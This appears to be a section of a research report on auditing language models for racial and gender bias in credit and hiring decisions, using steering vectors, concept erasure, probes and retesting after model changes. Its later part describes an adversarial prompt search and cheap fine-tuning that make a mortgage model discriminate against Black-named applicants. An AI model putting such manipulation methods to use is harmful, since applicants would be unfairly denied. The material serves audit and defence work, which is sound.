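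The model approved 27.27% of the White-named versions and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the White-named applicant and 10 the Black-named one. The matched-pairs formula gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a true gap as large as 1 point is unlikely with this prompt. The model's confidence, measured as its score for approval minus its score for denial, did not differ significantly by race either.

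Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the activations for White names from those for Black names at the last word position and averaged the result over all pairs. The length of this difference vector rose from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. It grew partly because activations tend to get larger in later layers. The difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations.

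The steering test used 100 pairs of applications, in which the model had approved 32 White-named and 31 Black-named versions. Between 5 and 40 times the difference vector was added to the activations at one layer. In layers 18 to 24, pushing the 32 approved White-named applications towards the Black average reversed almost all the approvals at 40 times the vector. The same push in early or late layers had little effect.

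The effect was weak in late layers, even though the difference vector is longest there. The vector might have been noise by that point, or the model might have learned not to use it. To find out, Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, a technique they call cross-layer steering. Adding the layer 46 vector at ten times its original length reversed all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late layers still carry information about race that could affect the decision, and that the model suppresses its influence.

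The effect was also lopsided, as pushing denied Black-named applications towards the White average rarely produced an approval. Qwen2.5-14B, which also made fair decisions, had the opposite asymmetry, with steering mostly reversing decisions on Black-named applications. Llama-3.1-8B made fair decisions too, but its steering results were unreliable because, in the layers where steering had an effect, the model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers. An auditor who forces a choice between two answers won't see this problem in the decisions, and should also ask for the total probability of the permitted answers.

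### How far the steering moved the activations

Adding the difference vector once moves an application's activation by the average effect of changing the name. When the researchers changed the actual names, the decision changed in only 22 of 1,500 pairs. Adding the vector 40 times moves the activation by about 40% of its own size, which may produce a state that no real application would.

In the earlier toy example, the two groups had average components of 5 and 1, a difference of 4, so steering by forty times the difference means a push of 160. If a later layer reacted only to components above 50, steering would trigger the reaction every time, but a real applicant never would. The result would show that the weights can turn information about race into a denial, but not that this happens with any real application. An auditor can check how realistic a push is by measuring the range of values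 that real applications produce along the same direction.

The draft also reports a placebo test of whether any change of name would have had the same effect. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with both names drawn from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals. But the draft doesn't mention rescaling the vectors to equal length. If a placebo vector is a quarter as long as the racial one, 40 times the placebo vector moves the activation only as far as 10 times the racial one. That smaller movement could explain the weaker effect.

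Some of the difference in length could also be an artefact. If the researchers drew both names at random from one pool, the differences between individual names would largely cancel in the average, whatever the model did with them. A fairer placebo would be the difference between two fixed sets of White-associated names, scaled to the length of the racial vector.

Cross-layer steering has the same problem. Suppose the difference vector is 200 long at layer 24 and 1,200 long at layer 46. Ten times the late vector is then 12,000, while 40 times the local one is 8,000. The late vector would have the larger effect at a lower multiple even if it contained no stronger signal. (The 200 is invented, but the draft does report that the difference only begins to grow around layer 24.)

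The asymmetry is hard to interpret because the draft reports how many decisions flipped, which depends on how close the applications were to the cut-off. Suppose steering shifts the approval score by 3 in whichever direction the researchers choose. If approved applications start 1 or 2 above the cut-off and denied ones start 5 below, steering reverses every approval and no denials, even though it shifts the score equally in both directions. Reporting the average change in the score for each direction would show whether steering is stronger in one of them. The reversal in Qwen2.5 doesn't rule out a chance effect, since almost any long enough vector will push a decision one way or the other, and the direction could easily differ between models.

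The draft's conclusion could still be right. The reversals were nearly complete, and 32 cases are enough to establish an effect that large. But the reversals came from a single prompt format and from pushes much larger than a name produces, so they are much stronger evidence that the model can use the information than that it does.

### An audit that stays within the model's normal range

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, avoid the largest of these problems by scaling the push to values the model produces on ordinary text. Their audit has six steps, shown here for a bank that uses a language model to rate borrowers:

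1. Describe the setting, including the inputs, the outputs and the people affected.
2. State what the decision should and should not depend on. Here it should not depend on gender.
3. Write test cases that resemble real ones, such as borrower profiles that leave gender out.
4. Find a gender direction from separate texts.
5. Steer each profile along that direction and record the ratings.
6. Calculate how strongly the ratings respond and compare the result with a limit.

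In step 5, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv,

where v̂ is the gender direction with length one, ρ is the activation's component along it relative to neutral texts, and v is the same direction rescaled. The subtraction works like affine concept editing, moving every profile to the same neutral value. The last term then adds a controlled amount of gender, from λ = −1 (masculine) to λ = 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. Cyberey and colleagues set the length of v from the model's activations on a validation set of texts, so that −1 and 1 roughly match the strongest signals the model normally shows.

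The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the ratings. If the predicted chance of bad credit is 42% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 38% at 1, the score is −2 percentage points. This is the change per unit of λ, so the difference between the masculine and feminine ends is twice as large. The method does not specify an acceptable limit, so the auditor should set one before seeing any results.

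Cyberey and colleagues compared the audit with black-box tests, which change the input and observe only the output, on four simulated tasks: criminal verdicts, credit ratings, university admissions and medical questions. On admissions and medical questions, both approaches mostly found differences of under 1 point. That is reassuring, because a method that found bias everywhere would be useless. The credit task, with 1,000 borrower profiles, gave these results in percentage points. A negative number means that women received fewer bad-credit predictions:

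| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

(Elsewhere the paper swaps −1.30 and −1.78 for Qwen2.5, which makes little difference.)

With Llama-3.1, changing the stated gender from male to female made almost no difference, but steering suggested a sizeable bias. The names column shows that the bias was real. When Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with names given almost exclusively to one sex, the gap rose to 4.26 points. They altered no activations in that test, so the model must have been using something those names conveyed. The effect depended heavily on the choice of names, and the gap fell to 1.26 points when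 they also included names whose bearers were at most 10% or at least 90% female.

An ordinary output test could therefore have found this bias if it had used those names. Steering gave the researchers a reason to look for a better test, which may be its most practical use in an audit.

They also checked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information. For each variable, such as credit history, they calculated a Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output that the variable explains by itself. On the credit task, steering changed the five largest shares by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. On the admissions task, the change from steering was larger in Ministral-8B, where the share explained by grades was 0.63 without any signal of gender or race and 0.58 or 0.59 with steering.

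#### When steering and output tests disagree

In the criminal task, the only evidence against the defendant was a sentence in African American Language or White Mainstream English. This table gives the differences in conviction rates, in percentage points. A positive number means that Black defendants fared worse:

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
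| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues take the conflict between the two black-box columns as a sign that black-box tests are unreliable, and the agreement in direction between the two steering columns as a sign that steering is more robust. The table can also be read as evidence that steering misses real behaviour, since all four models convicted defendants less often when the prompt said they were Black, and steering did not detect this at all. A model may use different internal mechanisms to respond to explicit statements of race and to dialect, and a single steering direction might not capture both.

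Agreement between two steering vectors also provides only limited support, since both could miss the same thing. The size of the effect can still vary a lot between them, and Saul-7B scored 19.66 with one vector and 4.62 with the other. The paper attributes this difference to the vectors coming from different layers and having different scales.

The objection about unnatural activations still partly applies to this audit. Each value of λ may be normal by itself, but Cyberey and colleagues apply the same value at every word position, whereas a real borrower's profile might produce a strong gender signal at the name and hardly any at the word "savings". Cyberey and colleagues also acknowledge that the texts they used for scaling may not resemble the inputs in a real audit.

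### What alignment training changes

After initial training, developers use alignment training to adapt language models to human norms and preferences. This may teach a model to keep an association out of its outputs without removing it internally, which could explain why some models have fair outputs but biased internals. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images. When a worker's gender was unclear, the models' activations associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but some or most of the models answered "male" when forced to choose. The mismatch existed before alignment training, and the training made it stronger.

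In hiring, alignment training seems to increase some biases, not just hide them. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten pairs of models before and after the training. Each model chose between two résumés 70,800 times, across 177 occupations, and the résumés stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and made the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. Overall, the study's 20 aligned models selected women 13% more often than comparable men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

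Part of this increase reflects a general change. The models chose almost at random before alignment training, which also made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Dividing the effects for the ten pairs by the weight on a year of education gives a different picture:

| Attribute | Before, in years of education | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +0.9 | +1.0 |
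| Disabled | −1.6 | −0.9 |

By this measure, the advantages grew slightly and the disability penalty shrank. Measured against grades instead, the advantages grew by 40 to 50% and the penalty still shrank. An employer should care most about the absolute effects, because they determine who gets the job. But the relative effects suggest that the training partly taught the models to act on whatever was in the résumé, including demographic information they had previously mostly ignored.

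Wang and colleagues also measured the change inside the models without adding any vectors. They changed one demographic label in the prompt and calculated how much of the resulting movement in the activation at the last word position pointed towards choosing the candidate rather than the competitor. In Olmo-3-32B, alignment training shifted this measure at the final layer by +0.44 for race, +0.27 for gender and −0.08 for disability. The signs match the changes in the hiring decisions, but the order by size does not, because across the ten pairs the training increased women's advantage more than Black candidates'.

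This approach has the advantage of using only activations from prompts the model actually processed. The measure is easiest to interpret at the final layer, just before the answer. Interpreting it at earlier layers requires assuming that later layers will not change the difference, and the mortgage experiment suggests that they may.

### Whether remaining information counts against the system

The case for counting it is that suppression may fail on prompts outside the output test. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this by having a second language model repeatedly rewrite the mortgage instructions in search of wording that would disadvantage Black-named applicants. None of the resulting prompts asked for racial discrimination. Over four searches, the best prompts produced these approval rates on 500 new pairs:

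| Search | White-named | Black-named | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% | 27.6 |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 21.6 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 7.8 |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 1.8 |

These gaps are stronger evidence than the steering results because the activations came from ordinary text. A bank is unlikely to use such a prompt by accident, and the two prompts with the largest gaps directed the model's attention to applicants' names. But Karvonen and Marks did not have to search for the company descriptions that produced large gaps in their résumé experiment.

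Tripathy and Buckmann also fine-tuned the mortgage model by training it further on 500 pairs of applications. This changed only 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters and cost less than a dollar in computing, but the model began to reject applicants with Black-sounding names at a much higher rate. However, the training explicitly rewarded the model for denying those applicants, so the result shows that someone can cheaply train a model to discriminate, not that the model already tended to. A useful control would train the same parameters to deny people whose surnames begin with a letter from A to M. If that worked just as well, the original result would be weak evidence about race in particular.

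These experiments don't show that the internal measurements predict which models will fail. The draft reports the prompt search and the fine-tuning for only one model, and leaves to future work whether models that respond more to steering are also easier to manipulate. Until someone answers that question, an assessor who is worried about prompts will learn more from testing prompts than from the internal measurements.

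Information that remains inside the model matters more directly when other software reads the activations. A recruiter might use a model's embeddings to search for candidates similar to a successful employee, without asking the model a question. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* points out that how the model would have answered is irrelevant in such systems. If the embeddings encode gender, the search may return mostly men even if the model has answered yes/no questions fairly.

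The opposing argument is that encoding a person's race is different from using it. A human recruiter usually knows an applicant's gender, and the law requires only that it not affect the decision. A model needs the same information to write "she" in a summary or to recognize a complaint about discrimination. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that suppressing a sensitive concept can make a model worse at detecting bias, based on a study of how language models handle the words "black" and "white" when they could refer to either race or colour.

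Even when a model can use a piece of information, that information may play a different role in its ordinary decisions than steering suggests. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an "expertise" direction by comparing sentences from self-described experts and novices, and applied it to a version of the task with 111 résumés. In Llama-3-8B, steering away from expertise cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Yet without steering, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, the opposite of what we would expect from the steering result.

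Fuentes and Mueller also found that demographic signals changed the expertise scores even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. They consider this a latent bias that could, in theory, surface later. A critic could reply that a small difference that never changes a decision harms nobody.

The critic seems right that a model shouldn't fail just because it encodes race. A rule that failed every model from which a probe could recover race would fail nearly all models, including many that treat applicants equally, and would reward developers for defeating probes. It would also judge systems by their internal differences, which is the mistake that FairGap exposed. But if pushing the model's internal representation of race within its normal range changes decisions, that is a specific reason to doubt the output tests, as it was for Llama-3.1 on credit ratings. The employer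 should then have to provide better output tests.

If an employer claims to have *removed* race, a probe that recovers race from the edited activations is direct evidence against that claim, whether or not the model uses the information.

### Steering a model that already has an edit

None of these experiments tested a model with a permanent edit like the employer's, and steering such a model can give a falsely reassuring result. Suppose the edit sets the component along u = (1, 0) to 3, so that (5, 4) becomes (3, 4). To test for sensitivity, an auditor adds 4u, which gives (7, 4). If the edit acts after that, it returns the activation to (3, 4), so the decision cannot change and the sensitivity score is always zero.

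The auditor should compute a new direction from data the engineers did not use. Suppose this gives w = (0.8, 0.6). Adding 5w to (3, 4) gives (7, 7), which the edit turns into (3, 7). The later layers receive a change of 3 instead of the 5 the auditor added. If the decision changes, the edit missed part of the attribute, or the new direction also contains something else, such as a qualification. If the decision doesn't change, the auditor should report how much of the addition reached the later layers, because the test is weak if the edit cancels most of it.

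### A procedure for separating encoded, usable and used information

Most of these steps require access to the model's activations, but the assessor can repeat the output test and try new résumés and prompts without it.

1. *Repeat the output test with scores.* For each matched pair, record how much more likely the model is to answer Yes than No, as log-odds. A name can change this score without changing the decision, and the difference could matter if the employer later moves the cut-off.

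2. *Test for encoding.* On new résumés, compare the groups' average activations and train several kinds of probe. Do this for qualified applicants separately, and repeat it with random labels as a check.

3. *Test for use by swapping.* Take two résumés that differ only in the name, and suppose their components along a race direction are 1 and 5. Run the first résumé, change its component to 5 partway through, and let the remaining layers finish. Both values come from real inputs, so the change is of a realistic size. In an edited model, use a direction along which a new probe still finds race.

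4. *Test for usability by steering.* Begin within the range that real résumés produce, then go beyond it, and note where decisions start to change. Compare the results with random vectors and same-race name vectors of equal length. Check that the model still gives valid answers and still responds to qualifications.

5. *Look for a real input that has the same effect.* If steering or swapping changes decisions, try names, colleges, addresses and job descriptions that produce a similar change in the activations. Then count the decisions.

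The swap can reveal a problem that the output test misses. Suppose changing the component from 1 to 5 lowers the log-odds of a Yes by 0.3, but changing the actual name has no effect. Some other route through the model must then be adding about 0.3 back. At an acceptance rate near 40%, either effect alone would shift that rate by about 7 percentage points. The decisions are fair only because the effects cancel, and a new prompt could weaken one without weakening the other.

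| Finding | What the assessor should conclude |
|---|---|
| No probe recovers the attribute | This is modest support for the claim of removal, limited to the probes and people in the test. |
| The attribute is encoded, but swapping and steering within the normal range change nothing | This does not count against the decisions. The employer should withdraw any claim to have removed the attribute. |
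| Only pushes far beyond the normal range change decisions | The model may be vulnerable to tampering. This is not evidence of biased decisions. |
| Steering within the normal range changes decisions, but the output test finds no gap | The output test may have used the wrong signals. The employer should test others before relying on the result. |
| Swapping changes the scores, but changing the name does not | The model uses the attribute, and two effects cancel. The fairness claim should cover only the prompts in the test. |
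| A realistic résumé or prompt produces a gap | The decisions are biased in that setting, whatever the internal tests found. |

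## Whether the result holds for new prompts, updated models and more capable models

Each result so far comes from one model, one edit and one set of prompts. An employer that tests its screening system in January may rewrite the prompt in March, compress the model in June to save money, and replace it with a newer version by December. If the employer still cites the January results, it is claiming that they apply to the changed system, and it needs separate evidence for that claim.

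### New prompts

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested whether an edit built on one kind of prompt works on others. They gave two small open-weight models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, invented profiles of university and job applicants. To measure bias, they ran each profile four times, with names that signalled a White, Black, Latino and Asian applicant, and took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, multiplied by 100. A profile scores 0 if the four decisions agree, 43 if one differs from the rest, and 50 if they split evenly.

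They searched for a subspace (a set of directions) rather than computing a direction by subtracting group averages. They wanted a subspace where copying one applicant's component into another applicant's activation would change the decision in the same way as swapping the names. In Gemma, the best subspace used 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, at one layer and only at the last word position. Copying the component had the same effect as changing the name in up to 85% of test cases, compared with about 50% by chance.

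Nguyen and Tan then replaced every applicant's component in this subspace with the average over all races. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring, which they report as a reduction of 37 to 57%. At a score of 5.8, the choice of name still changed the decision on about one profile in eight.

The same method failed on LLaMA's hiring decisions. The score rose from 26.8 to 37.8 and the bias changed direction. The share of White applicants the model hired rose from 50% to 85%, while the share of Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%.

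To test transfer, the researchers took the subspace from Gemma's admissions prompts, which described each applicant in ordinary sentences, and used it in three other settings. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size.

| New setting | Bias score, before | After averaging | After random deletion | Accepted, before | Accepted, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 66% | 70% |
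| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | 54% | 74% |

With the bulleted list, the edited model rejected nearly everyone, even though the bias scores alone suggest that the edit worked in all three settings. It accepted 1.25% of Asian and 5.25% of Black applicants, so the ratio of the lowest acceptance rate to the highest fell from 0.84 to 0.24. LLaMA is an even plainer example. When Nguyen and Tan applied its admissions subspace to hiring, it accepted every applicant, which gives a perfect bias score of 0.

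The result for stated race is doubtful for a different reason. Replacing the whole activation with an average reduced the score to 5.1, almost as much as replacing only the race subspace, so we can learn little about the subspace from the improvement. Gemma also treated stated race quite differently from names. It favoured applicants with White names, but when the profile stated race, it accepted only 19% of White applicants and 57% to 71% of the others.

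Only the transfer from admissions to hiring looks like a success, and even there the random deletion produced much of the reduction. Transfer between layouts also worked in only one direction. Deleting a subspace found with bulleted lists reduced the score on ordinary sentences from 10.9 to 6.4 and hardly changed the acceptance rate. Nguyen and Tan call this puzzling and conclude that engineers will probably have to tailor the edit to each setting.

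Karvonen and Marks had more success applying directions from synthetic scenarios to real résumés. Their models were larger, and they edited one direction for race at every layer and word position. Nguyen and Tan changed a quarter of the activation's dimensions at a single point. They had chosen those dimensions for their effect on admissions decisions, so the subspace probably contained a good deal about admissions as well as race. This may explain the difference, but nobody has run both edits on the same models and prompts.

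An employer with many prompt templates can test a random sample of them. If the edit passes on all 20 templates in a sample, the employer can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 14% of the templates in use. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 templates without a failure. Each template also needs enough matched pairs to give a reliable result, so this takes a lot of testing. Using fewer templates would greatly reduce it.

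### Long conversations

The context before a question can change activations as much as the question's layout can. Résumé screening usually uses a single prompt. A recruiting chatbot may exchange dozens of messages with an applicant before giving a rating, but engineers will probably have computed the attribute direction from short prompts.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied whether Gemma 3 27B's representations of factuality and ethics change over a conversation. To find a direction for factuality, they gave the model yes/no questions with both answers and trained a linear probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. They then added the same kind of question to the end of a conversation and checked whether the true answers still scored higher.

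In the simplest test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question wrongly. Within three exchanges, the probe scored the false answers above the true ones. The probe might have been measuring which answer was expected, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on examples that included opposite day. The new probe remained accurate on general science questions throughout later conversations. But after a conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, the probe scored false answers about the model's consciousness above true ones. When the model alternated between arguing the two sides of the question, the scores switched with its role. Stories the model presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

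They also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects on the answers at different points in a conversation.

None of this concerned race or gender, and the set of conversations was small. Still, it gives a reason to test long conversations separately, and the likely damage depends on the type of edit. Take the earlier toy example, where affine concept editing sets the first entry to 3:

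| What the conversation does | Two matched applicants before the edit | After the edit | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 4) and (1, 4) | (3, 4) and (3, 4) | 0 |
| Swaps the groups' positions | (1, 4) and (5, 4) | (3, 4) and (3, 4) | 0 |
| Moves the difference to the second entry | (3, 6) and (3, 2) | (3, 6) and (3, 2) | 4 |

Affine editing still works if the difference between the two applicants reverses completely, because it gives both the same component along the edited direction, whichever side they started on. Steering would fail, because a push that used to counteract the bias could now add to it. But affine editing also fails if the model starts to represent the difference along another direction.

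Engineers can measure how far the direction has moved. They recompute the difference between the group means in the new setting and take the cosine c of the angle between that difference and the direction the edit removes. The edit leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the difference. This is 14% at a cosine of 0.99 and 44% at a cosine of 0.9, which many people would consider a close match. Sampling noise also lowers the cosine, so engineers should first compare two halves of the original data to see how close a match to expect when nothing has changed.

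### Changes that should trigger a retest

The same measurement is useful after any change to the system because it takes much less work than a full test of decisions. A poor match is a reason to stop using the edit until engineers have rebuilt it. Continuing to use the edit requires more evidence than a good match, since the later layers may respond differently even if the direction is the same.

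| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training can move the attribute direction or teach the model a new preference | The direction and the full decision test |
| Quantisation | Rounding the weights changes every activation slightly | The decision test, on the same résumés as before |
| New system prompt or layout | The model may represent the attribute differently, or be more inclined to use it | The decision test with the new text |
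| New model version | The old direction has no defined meaning in the new activations | Everything, including the construction of the edit |
| New software for running the model | The edit may no longer run | A check of the edited components, then a small decision test |
| New applicant pool or type of job | The signals of group membership may be different | The decision test with signals from the new pool |

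Even brief fine-tuning unrelated to hiring warrants a full retest, because it took little training to make the mortgage model discriminate.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. If the edit runs as a separate step after each layer, it still sets the component to the chosen value, so the main risk is that the direction has shifted or that close decisions have flipped. If engineers have built the edit into the weights, rounding them afterwards can restore a little of what the edit removed. The employer should test the compressed copy that it uses.

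A new version of a model can have activations of the same length as the old version's, so the old edit may run without an error message. But training can assign the entries differently each time, so the old race direction could correspond to something unrelated in the new model.

A simple software check would catch an update that switched the edit off without anyone noticing. If the edit should set a component to 3, engineers can log that component's value for a few résumés every day and raise an alarm whenever it isn't 3. The check cannot show that the decisions are fair.

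After any of these changes, the employer should run the old and new versions on the same matched pairs, compare the gaps, and count the decisions that changed. If the gap is 0.4 points in both versions but 9% of decisions have changed, the edited system now treats many applicants differently, and the unchanged gap could be a coincidence.

### Why a more capable model might be harder to edit

A replacement model is usually more capable than the old one. Some people worry that linear edits will stop working as models improve, because better models will represent attributes in more complicated ways. This worry has at least three versions, with different consequences for testing.

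A larger model might represent gender more nonlinearly, in a pattern like the earlier ±1 example, which a linear edit would leave unchanged.

*The encoding of gender becomes more redundant.* The model might use separate directions for names, colleges, pronouns and writing style. A linear edit can handle this only if engineers fit it to inputs that contain all of these signals. For example, if names separate the groups along (4, 0) and colleges separate them along (0, 4), an edit fitted only to names leaves the college difference intact.

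*The model infers the attribute again.* Even if the edit works perfectly where it acts, later layers might reconstruct the attribute from clues elsewhere in the résumé. Suppose each clue points to the right group 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 5 clues is then right 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 is right 79%. A more capable model may be better at noticing and combining the clues.

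| | More nonlinear | More redundant | Inferred again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes after a linear edit | At chance | Above chance on signals or word positions the edit did not cover | At chance where the edit acts, above chance in later layers |
| Nonlinear probes after a linear edit | Well above chance | Little better than linear probes | At chance where the edit acts, above chance in later layers |
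| Cost of erasure | Low for a linear edit, higher for a nonlinear one that works | Rises as engineers remove more directions | Low at one layer, higher if engineers must edit all of them |
| Decisions | The gap survives a linear edit but not a nonlinear one | The gap shrinks as engineers add directions | The gap survives on résumés with many clues and shrinks when engineers remove the clues |

All three could be true at once. An attribute can also need several dimensions without being nonlinear. For example, describing the differences between the means of four racial groups can take up to three directions, but a linear edit can remove them all.

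### What the evidence says about each hypothesis

#### More nonlinear

Researchers found linear structure in word vectors in 2013 and have since found it in much larger models, so size alone has not eliminated it. Karvonen and Marks's linear edit also closed most of the race gap in both sizes of Gemma-3 that they tested, and it lowered the 27B model's MMLU score less than the 12B model's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if linear edits worked less well in larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model had less bias to remove.

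In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) report a result that seems to support the worry. They measured the linear and nonlinear dimensions of the cloud of points that a model's activations form, using Pythia, a family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to account for 99% of the variation. The nonlinear dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point on the cloud, which may be curved.

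They estimated the nonlinear dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. In a cloud of dimension D, a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. That is half the points on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The linear dimension grew in proportion to the number of entries in the activation vector, reaching the thousands, while the nonlinear dimension stayed at around ten. In larger models, the activations therefore seem to lie on a low-dimensional shape that bends through more directions.

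That does not mean any particular attribute becomes nonlinear. A spiral staircase is a one-dimensional curve that needs three dimensions to contain it, but a person's progress up the stairs can be measured along a single straight direction, height. Gender could likewise be easy to read along one direction of a very curved cloud of activations. Lee and colleagues measured whole activations, not protected attributes, so their result doesn't show whether those attributes become nonlinear.

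*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing linear and nonlinear probes for 17 concepts, such as toxicity and academic tone, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It labels a concept nonlinear if a small neural network beats a linear probe by at least 0.03 in AUROC. Six concepts received that label in two of the models, and five did in the third. The count may be too high, because Agarwal also reports that the neural network did worse than the linear probe on two of the six. For most of the concepts, then, a nonlinear probe gained little or nothing. But none of the concepts was race or gender, and three models of similar size cannot show what happens as models grow. Some concepts may also have a shape that no single direction captures, such as days of the week, which could lie on a circle.

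#### More redundant

The best evidence on how much erasure reduces accuracy at other tasks comes from Akbari and colleagues, who ran Obliviator, their nonlinear method, on the biographies data with four models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B. They plot the loss of accuracy at predicting profession against the loss at predicting gender. GPT-2's curve closely matched BERT's, while Llama and DeepSeek kept more information about profession at the same level of erasure. When the method could use profession labels, DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy at predicting profession by the time gender probes were near chance. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent gender and profession more separately, which makes gender easier to remove.

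Their other measurements are more mixed:

| Measure | BERT | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in how often the classifier predicts each profession, before erasure | 0.0204 | 0.0205 |
| The same gap, after erasure | 0.0147 | 0.0120 |
| Gap in how often it recognises a person's true profession, before erasure | 0.157 | 0.152 |
| The same gap, after erasure | 0.046 | 0.066 |
| Time to erase gender without profession labels | 483 seconds | 425 seconds |
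| Time to erase gender with profession labels | 750 seconds | 1,716 seconds |

Both gaps compare men with women. After erasure, DeepSeek did better than BERT on one gap and worse on the other. DeepSeek, the larger model, lost less of its useful information, but erasure with labels took more than twice as long on it. Slower individual steps explain only a small part of that difference.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to capability, because the four models also differ in design, training data and activation size (from 768 to 4,096 entries). Akbari and colleagues used BERT's summary vector for each biography but averaged the activations of all the words for the other three models. That difference alone could change how easily a method separates gender from profession.

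Part of the accuracy loss from erasure also doesn't depend on the model. In the earlier example, 40% of men and 20% of women are qualified. After perfect erasure, a rule must select both groups at the same rate, s. Its error rate is then at least |0.4 − s| for men and |0.2 − s| for women, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. A better model cannot lower this minimum, so comparisons between models should look at the error above it.

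Lampinen and colleagues compared sizes within one family, which avoids many of these problems. Their conversations changed the factuality direction greatly in Gemma 3 27B, somewhat less in the 12B model and very little in the 4B model. This suggests a danger different from those in the three hypotheses. The attribute may remain linear at every moment, but its direction may depend more on the context in larger models, so an edit with a fixed direction would stop matching it sooner. This danger is closest to the redundancy hypothesis, because the remedy would again be to fit the edit to a wider range of inputs.

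An older paper, *Representations as Language* (Conklin and Smith, 2024), found instead that larger models compress their representations more. This is weak evidence because the largest model tested had activations with only 256 entries and was trained on narrow tasks, such as translating questions into database queries.

#### Inferred again

Obliviator's results are not evidence for or against this hypothesis. Akbari and colleagues edited the finished embeddings and trained a separate classifier on them, so there were no later layers of the language model to reconstruct what the edits removed.

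One of Nguyen and Tan's controls is more informative. In Gemma's admissions task, they replaced the whole activation at layer 10 with the average over a batch of applicants. The model's acceptance rates hardly changed:

| | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Whole activation averaged | 56.5% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 61.3% |

If they made this change only at the last word position, as their description suggests, and each batch mixed applicants of different races, then that position held no information about any individual applicant after layer 10. The racial gaps came back anyway, so the later layers must have read the names, or something computed from them, at other positions. This happened in a model with 2 billion parameters, so an edit at one position can fail even in a model that isn't very capable.

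It is unknown whether larger models do this more effectively. Editing every layer and position blocks the easiest route, and it worked on 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. But most of those résumés signalled race and gender with names and pronouns. If larger models do have an advantage, it would appear on résumés with many weak clues.

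When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its notes give gender another way to affect the answer. The model could refer to the candidate as "she", and that word would then be input for everything it writes afterwards. An edit applied at every position would also act on the new word, but only along the directions the edit already covers. An employer that uses such a model should test it with the reasoning switched on and compare the notes for matched applicants.

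Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that attributes become more nonlinear as models become more capable, and it leaves the other two hypotheses open. The models tested are also small by current standards. The largest has 27 billion parameters, and the comparison of erasure's drawbacks only includes models with up to 7 billion.

### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

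A better experiment would use one family of models in several sizes and keep everything else the same. Gemma 3 is a natural choice because earlier work covered its 4B, 12B and 27B versions. However, a family with five or more sizes would show a trend more clearly.

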